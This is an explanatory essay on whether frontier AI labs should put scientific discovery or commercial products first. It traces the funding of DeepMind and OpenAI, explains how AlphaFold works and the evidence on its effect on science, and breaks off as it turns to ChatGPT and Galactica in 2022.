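# Scientific Discovery or Products: What a Frontier AI Lab Should Put First

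## Two research labs and who paid for them, 2010 to 2021

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the most capable level of its time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best-known examples. Each has a limited number of computer chips and people who know how to use them, and has to decide what they work on. While chips are answering customers' questions, they can't train the next model or search for proteins that might lead to a drug, and researchers making a chatbot faster have less time for materials science. The people who run the labs have disagreed for years about which job should come first, and their labs have often acted differently from what they said.

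People in the field call a lab's computing power compute and measure it in chips, hours of chip time or money. Some of it goes to training, which produces or improves a model. Much of the rest goes to inference, which runs a finished model for customers or the lab's own staff. A lab pays for training before the model brings in any revenue, while the cost of inference rises with each new user.

Training also produces different kinds of model. A specialised scientific model does one scientific job, such as predicting the shape of a protein. A general-purpose model, usually built on language, does many kinds of task. A lab can sell it to individuals as a consumer product, such as the ChatGPT app, or to organisations as an enterprise product, such as a coding agent or paid access to the model for a company's own software. These categories overlap, since a chemist and a call centre can use the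 same general-purpose model. Still, whoever pays for the training usually gets a say in what the lab does next.

Two labs faced that problem early, and neither had anything to sell. DeepMind opened in London in 2010 and OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015. Both wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though labs define it differently.

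### DeepMind's two steps

Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, had been a child chess prodigy and a video game developer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he recalled pitching British venture capitalists in 2010 with a two-line business plan: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Britain had few venture capitalists, and the plan confused the ones he met. The first line meant building AGI, and the second meant, above all, using it for science and medicine. Scientific discovery was therefore the plan's purpose, but building AGI came first. Hassabis told this story sixteen years later, after winning a Nobel Prize, so his account deserves some caution, but it fits the order in which DeepMind took on its projects.

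DeepMind initially raised only £2 million, £1.4 million of it from the American investor Peter Thiel, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an investigation in the magazine 1843 that drew on 25 mostly anonymous sources. Thiel had told a conference in 2009 that his biggest fear about the future was that the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far surpasses our own, would take too long to arrive. Few investors shared that fear, and it made Thiel a good match for a company with no product.

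DeepMind spent this money on teaching software to play video games. Hassabis gave McDowell's audience several reasons for starting with games. They are self-contained, and people designed them to be hard for other people. A program can play the same game any number of times without hurting anyone. Most usefully, games have scores. DeepMind was betting on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Researchers had used the method mostly on toy problems such as grid worlds, and nobody knew if it would work on anything bigger.

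The team began with Pong, the simplest of the 1970s Atari games. Their program, DQN, received only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, not the game's internal record of the ball's position and speed. Hassabis remembers that for six months, though he concedes it may have been two, the program couldn't win a single point and kept losing 21–0. The founders were taking no salary, the money was running out, and he began to wonder if they had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, possibly by luck, then many points, and then whole games. The Atari work became DeepMind's first paper in *Nature*.

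Hassabis has since set out a more general test for choosing problems, and it explains the move from games to biology better than the anecdotes do. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he told a Google colleague that he first looks for a problem that amounts to a search through too many combinations to check one by one. There must also be enough data to learn the general shape of the space, or a simulator that can generate more, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise.

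The board game Go easily meets all of these conditions. It has about 10^170 possible positions, its rules serve as a perfect simulator, and the objective is to win. A protein starts as a chain of amino acids and folds into one of something like 10^300 possible shapes. The objective comes from physics, because the chain tends to settle where its free energy is lowest. But protein data was much harder to get. A Go program can generate millions of new games overnight by playing itself, while there were only about 150,000 known protein structures, which biologists had worked out one at a time over decades with very expensive equipment. Games let DeepMind find out whether its methods worked at all in a setting where data was easy to generate.

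In his chapter of the interview book *Architects of Intelligence*, Demis Hassabis called games "just our training domain". In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol with strategies that human players had not found in more than two thousand years of the game. Hassabis said he had been waiting for a machine to come up with something novel before turning to science. When the team returned from the match in Seoul, they started AlphaFold, the model that predicts protein structures.

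### What Google bought and what it promised

By then Google owned DeepMind, which it had bought in January 2014 for a price that reporters have put at anything from $400 million to £400 million (then well over $600 million). Thiel and the other early backers made a return of 5,000%, according to 1843 magazine. In an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said that he and his colleagues knew they were in some ways underselling. They had also turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg, whose company is now called Meta. Hassabis said they chose Google for the sake of the mission, because Google's enormous compute would get DeepMind to AGI and to its scientific questions sooner. He told Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, that this might turn out to be the most important acquisition Google had ever made.

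Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, argues that DeepMind's sale to Google gave it a cash-rich parent, something OpenAI and Anthropic were still scrambling to find twelve years later (Axios, *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, 2026).

The deal left DeepMind with some independence. Hassabis sold on the condition that Google would not allow armed forces unrestricted use of the technology, for instance in autonomous weapons. The lab also kept its own leadership in London and, according to Sifted, a publication that covers European start-ups, spent years using its parent's money and hardware for blue-sky research on subjects from robotics to protein folding. But DeepMind was still legally a subsidiary, and its managers would spend years trying to change that.

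The accounts that DeepMind filed each year with Companies House, the British business registry, show what the arrangement cost. BNN Bloomberg reported the figures for 2017 and 2018, and Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) reported those for 2019.

| Year | Revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54.4 million | £302.2 million |
| 2018 | £102.8 million | £470.2 million |
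| 2019 | £265.5 million | £476.6 million |

The losses for the three years add up to about £1.25 billion. Google and its parent, Alphabet, covered them, at first by lending. At the end of 2018 DeepMind owed £1.04 billion that was due within the year, including an £883 million loan from its owner. According to the 2019 accounts, Google's Irish unit waived the repayment and interest on a loan of £1.1 billion. In both years' accounts, the parent also promised to keep supporting DeepMind for at least another year. Such promises are normal for a loss-making subsidiary, but DeepMind could plan research over a decade while its owner had guaranteed its funding for twelve months.

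Bloomberg attributed DeepMind's revenue largely to research and development that DeepMind did for its own parent, so two parts of one company set the price of that work. If Google had paid more, DeepMind's loss would have shrunk or vanished with no change in what it did. The figures are therefore a fair guide to how much Google was willing to put in, but not to whether the research was worth the money.

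Most of that money went on people. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* reported £468 million for "staff and other related costs" in 2019, or nearly half a million pounds for each of around 1,000 employees. Leading AI researchers could ask for more than $1 million a year because Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft were also trying to hire them. Neither a university nor a start-up funded by Thiel's £1.4 million could have matched that pay.

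In return, DeepMind had time to go after deep scientific problems. Hassabis told Fortune that "having the resources and the time" to do so was one benefit of belonging to Google, and his best example was AlphaFold.

DeepMind's managers still wanted a different legal footing. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* quotes a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to them, senior managers had negotiated for years for an independent legal structure, arguing that their research was sensitive, and DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that Google had called off the talks. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, adds that the managers' proposals had included a partial spin-out and a legal form that non-profit groups use. Instead they got an ethics board, made up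 mostly of Google executives, to review DeepMind's work. Google refused only months after AlphaFold's success in 2020, so a major scientific result did not give the managers enough leverage to win independence.

### A nonprofit with a billion dollars in pledges

Google's purchase of DeepMind also helped to produce its main rival, OpenAI. When Fortune's interviewer suggested to Hassabis that Elon Musk and Sam Altman had started OpenAI because they feared a Google monopoly on AI, he agreed that there had been "butterfly effects" and added that AlphaGo's victory had mattered as well. OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 and the match took place the following year, so the victory can't have prompted the founding, but it may well have spurred the founders on.

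OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a nonprofit whose goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It reasoned that a lab with no financial obligations could concentrate on doing good. It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Musk, Altman, Thiel, Amazon Web Services and several others had together committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

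That last expectation turned out to be the weak point, though it made sense for OpenAI in 2016. Altman described that period in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025). About fourteen people worked around whiteboards, with a strong conviction about where AI was going but no real plan of action and no product in mind. The team tried to build one system that could play a video game and another that could control a robot hand, partly to have something to test besides research papers. One person, and later a team, got interested in training models on raw text.

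In early 2017, OpenAI's founders tried to estimate how much compute AGI might need. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, they concluded that it would cost billions of dollars a year, far more than any of them thought they could raise as a nonprofit. In this account, everyone involved, including Musk, agreed that they would need a for-profit company, but they disagreed over who should run it. Musk wanted either full control or a merger with Tesla, his car company, and then he left. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so it gives only one side of the dispute. At the time he left, OpenAI gave a milder reason, that Tesla's growing interest in AI had given him a conflict of interest (Fortune, 2019).

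In both versions, OpenAI lost funding when Musk, its biggest initial donor, cut his commitment and stepped down from the board in early 2018. So OpenAI had also had a rich patron, and it learned that one can leave quickly. Fortune pointed to a second handicap, which was that OpenAI paid market rates for server time, while many rival labs didn't have to because they belonged to companies that owned large cloud computing businesses.

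Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warns against taking the founding story at face value, because the lack of a business model in 2015 doesn't show that the founders weren't thinking about profit. The public record doesn't show what they privately hoped for, but it does show that the structure they announced had no way to pay for what they decided they needed about fifteen months later.

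### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's billion

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a new kind of company it called "capped-profit", in which investors and employees could own stakes with a limited return. OpenAI (2019) said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, so it had decided to grow much faster than planned and would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and hiring. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the original nonprofit.

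In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after that stake had generated $1 billion. Some critics thought this was too high to be a real limit. OpenAI answered that a company that built AGI would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed its investors. Both points can be true, because the cap would limit investors' returns only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale that few companies ever have.

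The nonprofit board's control of the company mattered more, at least on paper. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including payouts. Every investor and employee signed papers accepting that the duty to the mission came before their returns.

In the announcement, OpenAI, which then had around 100 people, said it believed it could create the most value by working only on new AI technologies, "not commercial products". It hoped to wait until it had built safe AGI before working out how to earn a return.

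Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that the most obvious way to cover the cost of computing was to build a product, but rejected this because it "would mean changing our focus". Instead, it planned to license some of its pre-AGI technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling it. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the two companies agreed to jointly develop new supercomputing technology on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft (2019) presented the partnership as a way to extend what Azure could do.

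That October, Altman said that the billion was cash, not Azure credits, and Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that OpenAI would run its AI projects only on Azure (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*). Any of the cash that OpenAI spent on cloud computing therefore went back to Microsoft. For its billion, Microsoft got a demanding cloud customer, first place in the queue for OpenAI's technology and a share of any profits up to the cap. OpenAI got its supercomputers but gave up the freedom to buy computing elsewhere.

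### The first product

In June 2020, less than a year after the Microsoft deal, OpenAI started selling access to its models through an API (application programming interface), which let other companies' software send text to the models and get text back. The models came from the GPT-3 family, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The API was an enterprise product, since its customers were developers and companies.

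When OpenAI (2020) announced its API, it explained why it was releasing a commercial product. Products were one way to make sure it had enough money to succeed. Watching customers use the system would also teach the company how to deploy more powerful ones safely, an idea that grew into its policy of iterative deployment. The API also gave OpenAI control, because it could review each application before launch and cut off a customer who used the model for spam or harassment, which is impossible once anyone can download the model. OpenAI had let people download GPT-2, the previous model, but it sold access to GPT-3, and in September 2020 it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

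Altman gave a Sequoia Capital audience a less tidy account. He recalled that the team thought GPT-3 was rather cool but couldn't work out what to do with it. At Y Combinator, the start-up programme he used to run, he had noticed that offering an API usually worked out well somehow, so OpenAI offered one for GPT-3 and hoped that someone would find a use for the model. Hardly anyone outside Silicon Valley paid attention. The only real businesses he could remember anyone building on it wrote advertising copy, which was about the only task GPT-3 did well enough to be worth paying for. But people kept chatting to the model on the test page, although it was terrible at conversation, and this eventually led OpenAI to build ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

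### Does scaling need a business?

Altman gave his main reason for this in the same talk. After GPT-3 the company wanted to build GPT-4, and it was "heading into the world of billion-dollar models". He said these are hard to fund as pure science, even for something like a particle accelerator. His argument was that bigger models, trained with more compute, are the way to reach AGI, and each generation costs far more than the last. Donors won't give that much year after year for research alone, so the lab must find a business that can pay for it.

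Others at OpenAI made the same case with some regret. In a Stanford talk posted online by STVP (2024), the university's entrepreneurship programme, an OpenAI speaker said it would be preferable, in a meaningful sense, for the company to stay a nonprofit until its mission was complete. The price of data centres made that impractical, and the speaker said most of the money that AI start-ups raise goes to cloud providers. Altman sounded less regretful that spring when he told Stanford students, as Fortune (2024) reported, that he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year as long as it could find a way to pay the bills.

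DeepMind produced AlphaGo and AlphaFold while selling almost nothing to the public, and it lost about £1.25 billion in three years. A business still paid for the research, because DeepMind's money came from Google, which earned it by selling advertising. DeepMind spent mostly on salaries, which grow when a lab hires, whereas Altman was worried about the cost of chips, which grew with every new model even if the lab hired no one.

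I think the argument holds up reasonably well for what it covers.

In 2019 there was no sign of a donor ready to give billions every year, and OpenAI's one large donor had already pulled back. But Altman's argument is about the cost of scaling one general-purpose model. A lab that wanted to spend five years on a specialised scientific model, with a good team and a modest amount of compute, would need much less money, and his argument doesn't show that it would have to sell anything. It also doesn't show how much of the lab's effort the business should take up once it exists.

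### A patron or customers

A rich patron lets a lab choose problems by how much they matter and keep working on them through failures. DeepMind's researchers could lose at Go, and later get protein shapes wrong, without a customer cancelling a contract. But the patron also owns the lab. Google could decline to give DeepMind a separate legal structure, and DeepMind's managers had no other funder and no vote that could overrule Google. The patron's needs can also change. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other big AI group, and Hassabis told Fortune that even Google didn't have enough compute for two frontier projects.

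Investors and customers can supply more money than most patrons would, and the lab keeps its own board and name. Customers also show a lab things it wouldn't have found by itself, as the people chatting on OpenAI's test page did. But both take up a lab's attention. Brockman's note on the Microsoft deal had warned that a product would change the company's focus, and after June 2020 some of OpenAI's people were reviewing customers' applications and keeping a service running. Investors expect returns, and OpenAI's largest investor also owned the only computers it could use. So although OpenAI had avoided becoming a subsidiary, it could not easily have left Microsoft.

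Each lab's funding mixed the two arrangements. Google was DeepMind's main customer as well as its owner, and Microsoft acted much like a patron in 2019 when it put a billion dollars into OpenAI, which said it didn't want to make products. The clearest difference in those years was in what each lab could postpone. OpenAI needed a source of revenue before it could build its next model, while DeepMind could keep a team on protein folding from 2016 until it succeeded because Google covered its losses.

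## AlphaFold: how it works and who gained from it

People who want frontier labs to put science first usually point to AlphaFold. DeepMind spent years trying to predict protein structures, a problem biologists had worked on for half a century. It largely solved the problem and released its predictions for free. In 2024 Hassabis and John Jumper, who created AlphaFold 2 with a team at the lab, shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Whether a lab could do the same in other sciences depends a good deal on how the model works, because it relied on data and a testing system that others had spent decades building.

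### The protein-folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. DNA encodes their order, so biologists can read it cheaply from a genome, and public databases hold hundreds of millions of these sequences. The shape the chain folds into largely determines what the protein does, including which other molecules can attach to it.

Finding a protein's shape takes an experiment, most often X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the structure from the pattern the crystal scatters. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, estimate that one structure costs $100,000 or more and takes months to years. By their count, half a century of this work had produced about 130,000 distinct structures, covering fewer than 0.1% of known proteins. Working on an industrial scale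 didn't help much. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, describe an American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 and published structures for fewer than 3% of its chosen proteins.

DeepMind wanted to compute a protein's shape from its sequence alone. Trying every possible shape was hopeless. Mohnen and Gans point out that even with a list of candidates, nobody had a formula accurate enough to tell the right shape from wrong ones that scored almost as well. Some researchers simulated the physics of the chain, which proved very hard even for medium-sized proteins. Others looked for clues in evolution, and AlphaFold draws most on their work.

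### From a sequence to a shape

AlphaFold 2 starts from the amino-acid sequence of one protein. It searches databases for related sequences, many from other species, and lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. This table contains clues about the protein's shape. Two amino acids can be far apart on the chain but touch once it folds. If a mutation makes one of them bulkier, the protein may stop working unless the other shrinks, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. When two columns vary together, those positions are probably close to each other in the folded protein.

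The network also keeps a second table, with a cell for every pair of amino acids. Each cell holds the network's current estimate of how the two relate, including how far apart they are. Both tables go through 48 rounds of processing in a component called the Evoformer. In every round, the alignment updates the pair table, and the pair table changes how the network reads the alignment. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with earlier work, which passed evolutionary information to the pair table only once.

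The distances also have to make geometric sense. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. The Evoformer therefore updates its estimate for each pair using the other two sides of every triangle the pair belongs to. *Match and Correct* (2026) examines this process by decoding distances at each of the 48 layers of OpenFold, an open-source version of the model. It offers the hypothesis that the alignment side gathers evolutionary evidence while the pair side refines the geometry.

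Next, the network builds a 3D model. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that can move and rotate on its own. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the network shifts them into place over several steps. It ignores the links between pieces while it does this, because keeping the chain intact would make it much harder to adjust every part at once. Then the whole network runs again with its output as an extra input. Jumper and colleagues tracked two of their test proteins through four passes. One reached the right shape early, while the other changed shape several times and needed almost all of the processing.

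Finally, the model gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the predicted structure around it would match an experimental one. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the score tracked actual accuracy fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.76. However, Hill and Stein's March 2026 draft cites a comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place.

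DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that laboratories have solved. It then used the network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, and trained a new copy on the archive and the confident predictions together. The final training run took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's own chips, a small job for a company that size. The earlier years of failed designs cost far more, mostly in salaries.

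### The blind test

Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a competition called CASP have collected protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. Teams predict the structures without being able to train on the answers or choose a test that suits them, and assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results.

The main accuracy measure is the GDT_TS score, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one, count the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true position, and average the four results. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. A prediction that got 60%, 85%, 95% and 100% at the four distances would score 85. Assessors had long treated a score of 90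 as equal in accuracy to an experiment.

Until 2016 the winning teams' averages rarely passed 40, according to Hill and Stein. The first AlphaFold scored almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 at CASP14, the 2020 round. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best team (both figures leave out the worst-placed 5% of each protein). AlphaFold 2 also did well outside the competition, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer chains that had no close relative in the training data.

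Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were among the assessors, wrote in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that DeepMind's models were often essentially indistinguishable from experimental structures. Google DeepMind's own announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), went further and called the program "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge". John Moult, who co-founded CASP, was more careful and said the problem was solved "in some sense".

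### AlphaFold 3, and what remains unsolved

Proteins rarely work alone, and most medicines are small molecules that attach to them. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. DeepMind built the model with Isomorphic Labs, its sister company for drug discovery.

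The new model relies much less on the alignment and mostly processes the pair table. It also builds the 3D structure differently, using diffusion, the method that image generators use. During training, the network learns to remove random noise from the positions of atoms. To make a prediction, it starts with a random cloud of atoms and removes the noise step by step. This works for any kind of molecule because the model no longer needs special rules for amino acids. But it can also produce an ordered structure for a part of a protein that has no fixed shape. DeepMind reduced this problem by training the model on an earlier AlphaFold's predictions, which show such regions as long loose loops.

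Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on 428 known pairs of a protein and a small molecule. It clearly beat the standard docking programs, which estimate how a molecule sits on a protein, even though those programs used information from the solved structure that a chemist wouldn't normally have. It did less well on RNA. On the ten RNA targets available from the 2022 CASP round, it beat other AI systems but not the best entry, which had help from human experts.

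Both versions predict static structures, but real proteins move. Abramson and colleagues describe a family of enzymes that stay open when nothing is attached and close around certain molecules. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases, and running it many times doesn't produce the range of shapes the protein takes in solution. Biologists often need to know which shape a protein takes in a particular situation, such as with a drug attached or in a cell membrane, and they can find out by experiment. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, Moult says a "whole string" of problems like these remains unsolved, including how molecules bind.

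### Over 200 million free predictions

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021, and on 22 July it put 365,000 predicted structures online with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a publicly funded centre near Cambridge. A year later the collection covered more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science. By September 2026, EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offered over 260 million predictions that anyone could download.

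*AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov et al., 2025) reports 4,501,953 users of the website, a count that includes everyone who ever opened it. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) counts only researchers who had written papers that cite AlphaFold 2 directly as part of their method, and estimates that there were about 63,000, still a large number for a four-year-old tool.

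A free database still needs someone to maintain it. The original predictions used protein sequences from April 2021, and biologists keep correcting those sequences. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) found in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* that by June 2025, 631 of the 20,504 full-length human entries conflicted with the current reference. EMBL-EBI and DeepMind updated the database that November. Outside groups have also added to it. Han, Narain and colleagues at Seoul National University, Nvidia and elsewhere worked with DeepMind staff to contribute about 8,000 confident predictions of how pairs of viral proteins fit together (*Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*).

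### What changed in the laboratories

Hill and Stein found that structural biologists solved proteins at almost the same rate after 2021 as before, and published just as often in the top journals, so AlphaFold did not simply replace experiments. It did change how they worked. To turn an X-ray pattern into a structure, crystallographers usually need a similar known structure as a starting guess. Before AlphaFold, that shut out the most unusual proteins. Hill and Stein's March draft shows that by early 2024, among crystal structures that were built from a starting guess and had no close known relative, more than half used an AlphaFold prediction as the guess.

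Hill and Stein's main test covers biologists who use structures. They took a curated list of 570,000 proteins, only 8% of which had an experimental structure when AlphaFold arrived. Those proteins served as the comparison group, because a prediction added little for them. For the rest, AlphaFold gave scientists their first look at the structure. Papers on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the solved ones, excluding papers that only reported a structure. The new papers were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which supports a causal link. Interest in unsolved proteins had been rising slowly before 2021, but the March draft still shows a jump after correcting for that trend. The rise started from a low base, because the solved proteins had about ten times as many papers each.

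One of the new papers came from Andrea Pauli's group, which studies fertilisation in zebrafish. The group had found an egg protein, Bouncer, that is needed for fertilisation, but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold supplied the structure of a little-known protein called Tmem81, which led the group to suspect that three sperm proteins, including Tmem81, join up to recognise Bouncer. Experiments supported the idea, and *Cell* published the work in 2024.

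Drug research didn't show the same rise. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins, an early step in finding a drug, and saw no shift towards proteins with newly predicted structures within three years. The estimates are noisy, and pharmaceutical companies don't publish much of this work. A shift may also take longer, since a team can't target a protein with a drug before it knows what the protein does in a disease.

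Economists disagree about whether AlphaFold led scientists to study less familiar proteins. Mohnen and Gans compared 530,495 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For proteins predicted with high confidence throughout, new experimental structures rose by 41% and repeat studies of already solved proteins by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins didn't rise, and those that appeared clustered near already known proteins. Laboratories produced more structures showing alternative shapes and attached molecules, but fewer new folds. By contrast, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2, mainly in work that cites it.

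Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Sun and colleagues tracked the average novelty of the whole field over time, while Mohnen and Gans compared well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones. The 41% rise for well-predicted proteins could also fit with Hill and Stein's flat total if laboratories moved their effort to those proteins from badly predicted ones. But Sun and colleagues saw the turn towards novelty most clearly among proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently, which is hard to reconcile with Mohnen and Gans's findings.

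The most favorable estimates come from Ampudia Vicente and Richardson of the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy. They link AlphaFold 2 to a 45 to 49% higher rate of experimental structure submissions among researchers who build on it. Those AlphaFold users published only 2.5% more papers, but papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles. Google DeepMind supported the study, although Innovation Growth Lab's *AI in Science* states that the group kept full control of the method and the report. The bigger problem is selection. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they can't establish cause, and if the total number of structures hardly changed, part of their 45% probably reflects busy laboratories adopting the tool first.

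It's also unclear which scientists gained most. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, found that researchers at lower-ranked universities increased their share of publications in top journals. Hill and Stein cite another economist who found that the most productive structural biologists were the most likely to adopt AlphaFold, and that the citation gap between them and everyone else widened.

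### Why Google kept so little of the value

Economists use "spillover" for the benefit an invention brings to people other than its inventor. AlphaFold's spillover was very large because DeepMind charged nothing for the predictions, and one person's download doesn't stop anyone else from using them. AlphaFold helped Pauli's group make a discovery and gave EMBL-EBI a resource that millions of people use.

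Most of an invention's value goes to other people even when the inventor charges for it. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value they created between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied their innovations, prices fell, and customers got the rest. At that rate, an invention would have to be worth about £21 billion to society for its owner to earn back DeepMind's 2019 staff bill of £468 million. AlphaFold accounted for only part of that bill, but Google also gave up the usual way of collecting even 2% of its value, which is to charge users.

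In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated what society gets back from research and development. They imagined a country that stops all research and development for a year, saving that year's budget but permanently losing a year of productivity growth. If the economy normally grows at rate g, future income is discounted at a yearly rate r, and research takes a share s of national income, each dollar of research returns (g/r)/s dollars. With growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and a research share of 2.7%, this gives about $13. After allowing for slow adoption and the other investment that growth needs, they found it hard to get the estimate below $4. Counting health gains or benefits abroad could push it above $20.

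These are averages over all research, including failures, so they don't show what AlphaFold was worth. Multiplying 200 million structures by $100,000 each, which gives $20 trillion, isn't a reliable estimate either, because it assumes someone would have paid for every structure. Even among the 570,000 carefully chosen proteins in Hill and Stein's March draft, only 14% had any paper about them between 2017 and 2024, apart from papers reporting structures. Nordhaus's estimate also covers ordinary commercial products, so the users of an office assistant probably keep most of its value too. AlphaFold's owner, however, collected unusually little.

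AlphaFold brought Google prestige, a Nobel Prize and the technical base for Isomorphic Labs. But Scientific American reported in August 2026, after DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team, that Hassabis's decision to give the tool away had reportedly caused friction inside Google because it earned little direct revenue. The magazine gave no names or sums, so it's hard to judge how serious the dispute was. Hassabis had seen no conflict in 2024. In a telephone interview for the Nobel Prize's website, he said that this kind of science needs a lot of computers, so "why not tap into private sector" money to pay for it. He said the golden era of Bell Labs had inspired him. A telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs, and its owner could afford to let other companies profit from the transistor. Google's search business gave DeepMind similar freedom, at least for a while.

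It is unclear how much of the benefit should be credited to DeepMind. Other teams also improved a great deal at CASP14, and an academic group published a competing program, RoseTTAFold, in 2021. Without DeepMind, someone else would probably have reached similar accuracy some years later. The world gained those years from DeepMind's investment, along with its decision to run the model on every known protein and publish all the predictions.

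### Which other problems look like this one

Protein folding fits the tests Hassabis applies when he picks a problem (a huge search space, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective) very well, partly because biologists had made it fit. They founded the Protein Data Bank in the early 1970s and filled it with structures that, at $100,000 each, would cost about $13 billion to produce again. They also set up the CASP competition, 26 years before AlphaFold 2 won it. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, an essay on AlphaFold's Lasker Award, stresses how much the program owed to this experimental work, none of which DeepMind had to pay for. Moult thinks CASP itself attracted the lab, since it could show "whether they succeeded or not in a clean way".

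Hassabis and Manyika also discuss weather, fusion, materials and mathematics. Weather is the closest match to protein folding because forecasters have decades of recorded observations and can check each forecast against the next day's weather. Mathematics has less need of past data because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Fusion researchers can use simulators, but these are only as good as the physics in them. Materials are harder because a model can propose a new crystal in seconds, but someone still has to make it in a laboratory. A useful material also has to be cheap and durable as well as stable, so no single score is enough to judge it.

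AlphaFold 3's results on RNA are a useful warning because they came from the same lab and model as its protein results. The public archive holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, and on RNA the model lost to a team with human experts. Protein motion is an even harder case. Mohnen and Gans note that neither motion nor binding has the "clean computational statement" that folding had, and a competition like CASP can't score predictions when nobody has defined the right answer. Drug development has a clear final test, whether the patient gets better, but reaching it usually takes 10 to 15 years.

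AlphaFold may also affect the data available to its successors. If laboratories now solve fewer unfamiliar folds, as Mohnen and Gans found, later models will have less training data where they are weakest. Individual laboratories have little reason to fill that gap, because solving an unusual, difficult structure mainly benefits whoever trains the next model. A company that wants a second AlphaFold may therefore have to pay for the experiments first, which DeepMind never had to do.

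## ChatGPT and the turn to assistants, 2022 to 2024

In November 2022, Meta and OpenAI released public demos of new language models about two weeks apart. Meta built Galactica for scientists and took the demo down within three days. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November as a free "research preview", and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. The other big labs then had to decide how much of their compute and staff to put into a chatbot.

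### Galactica's three days

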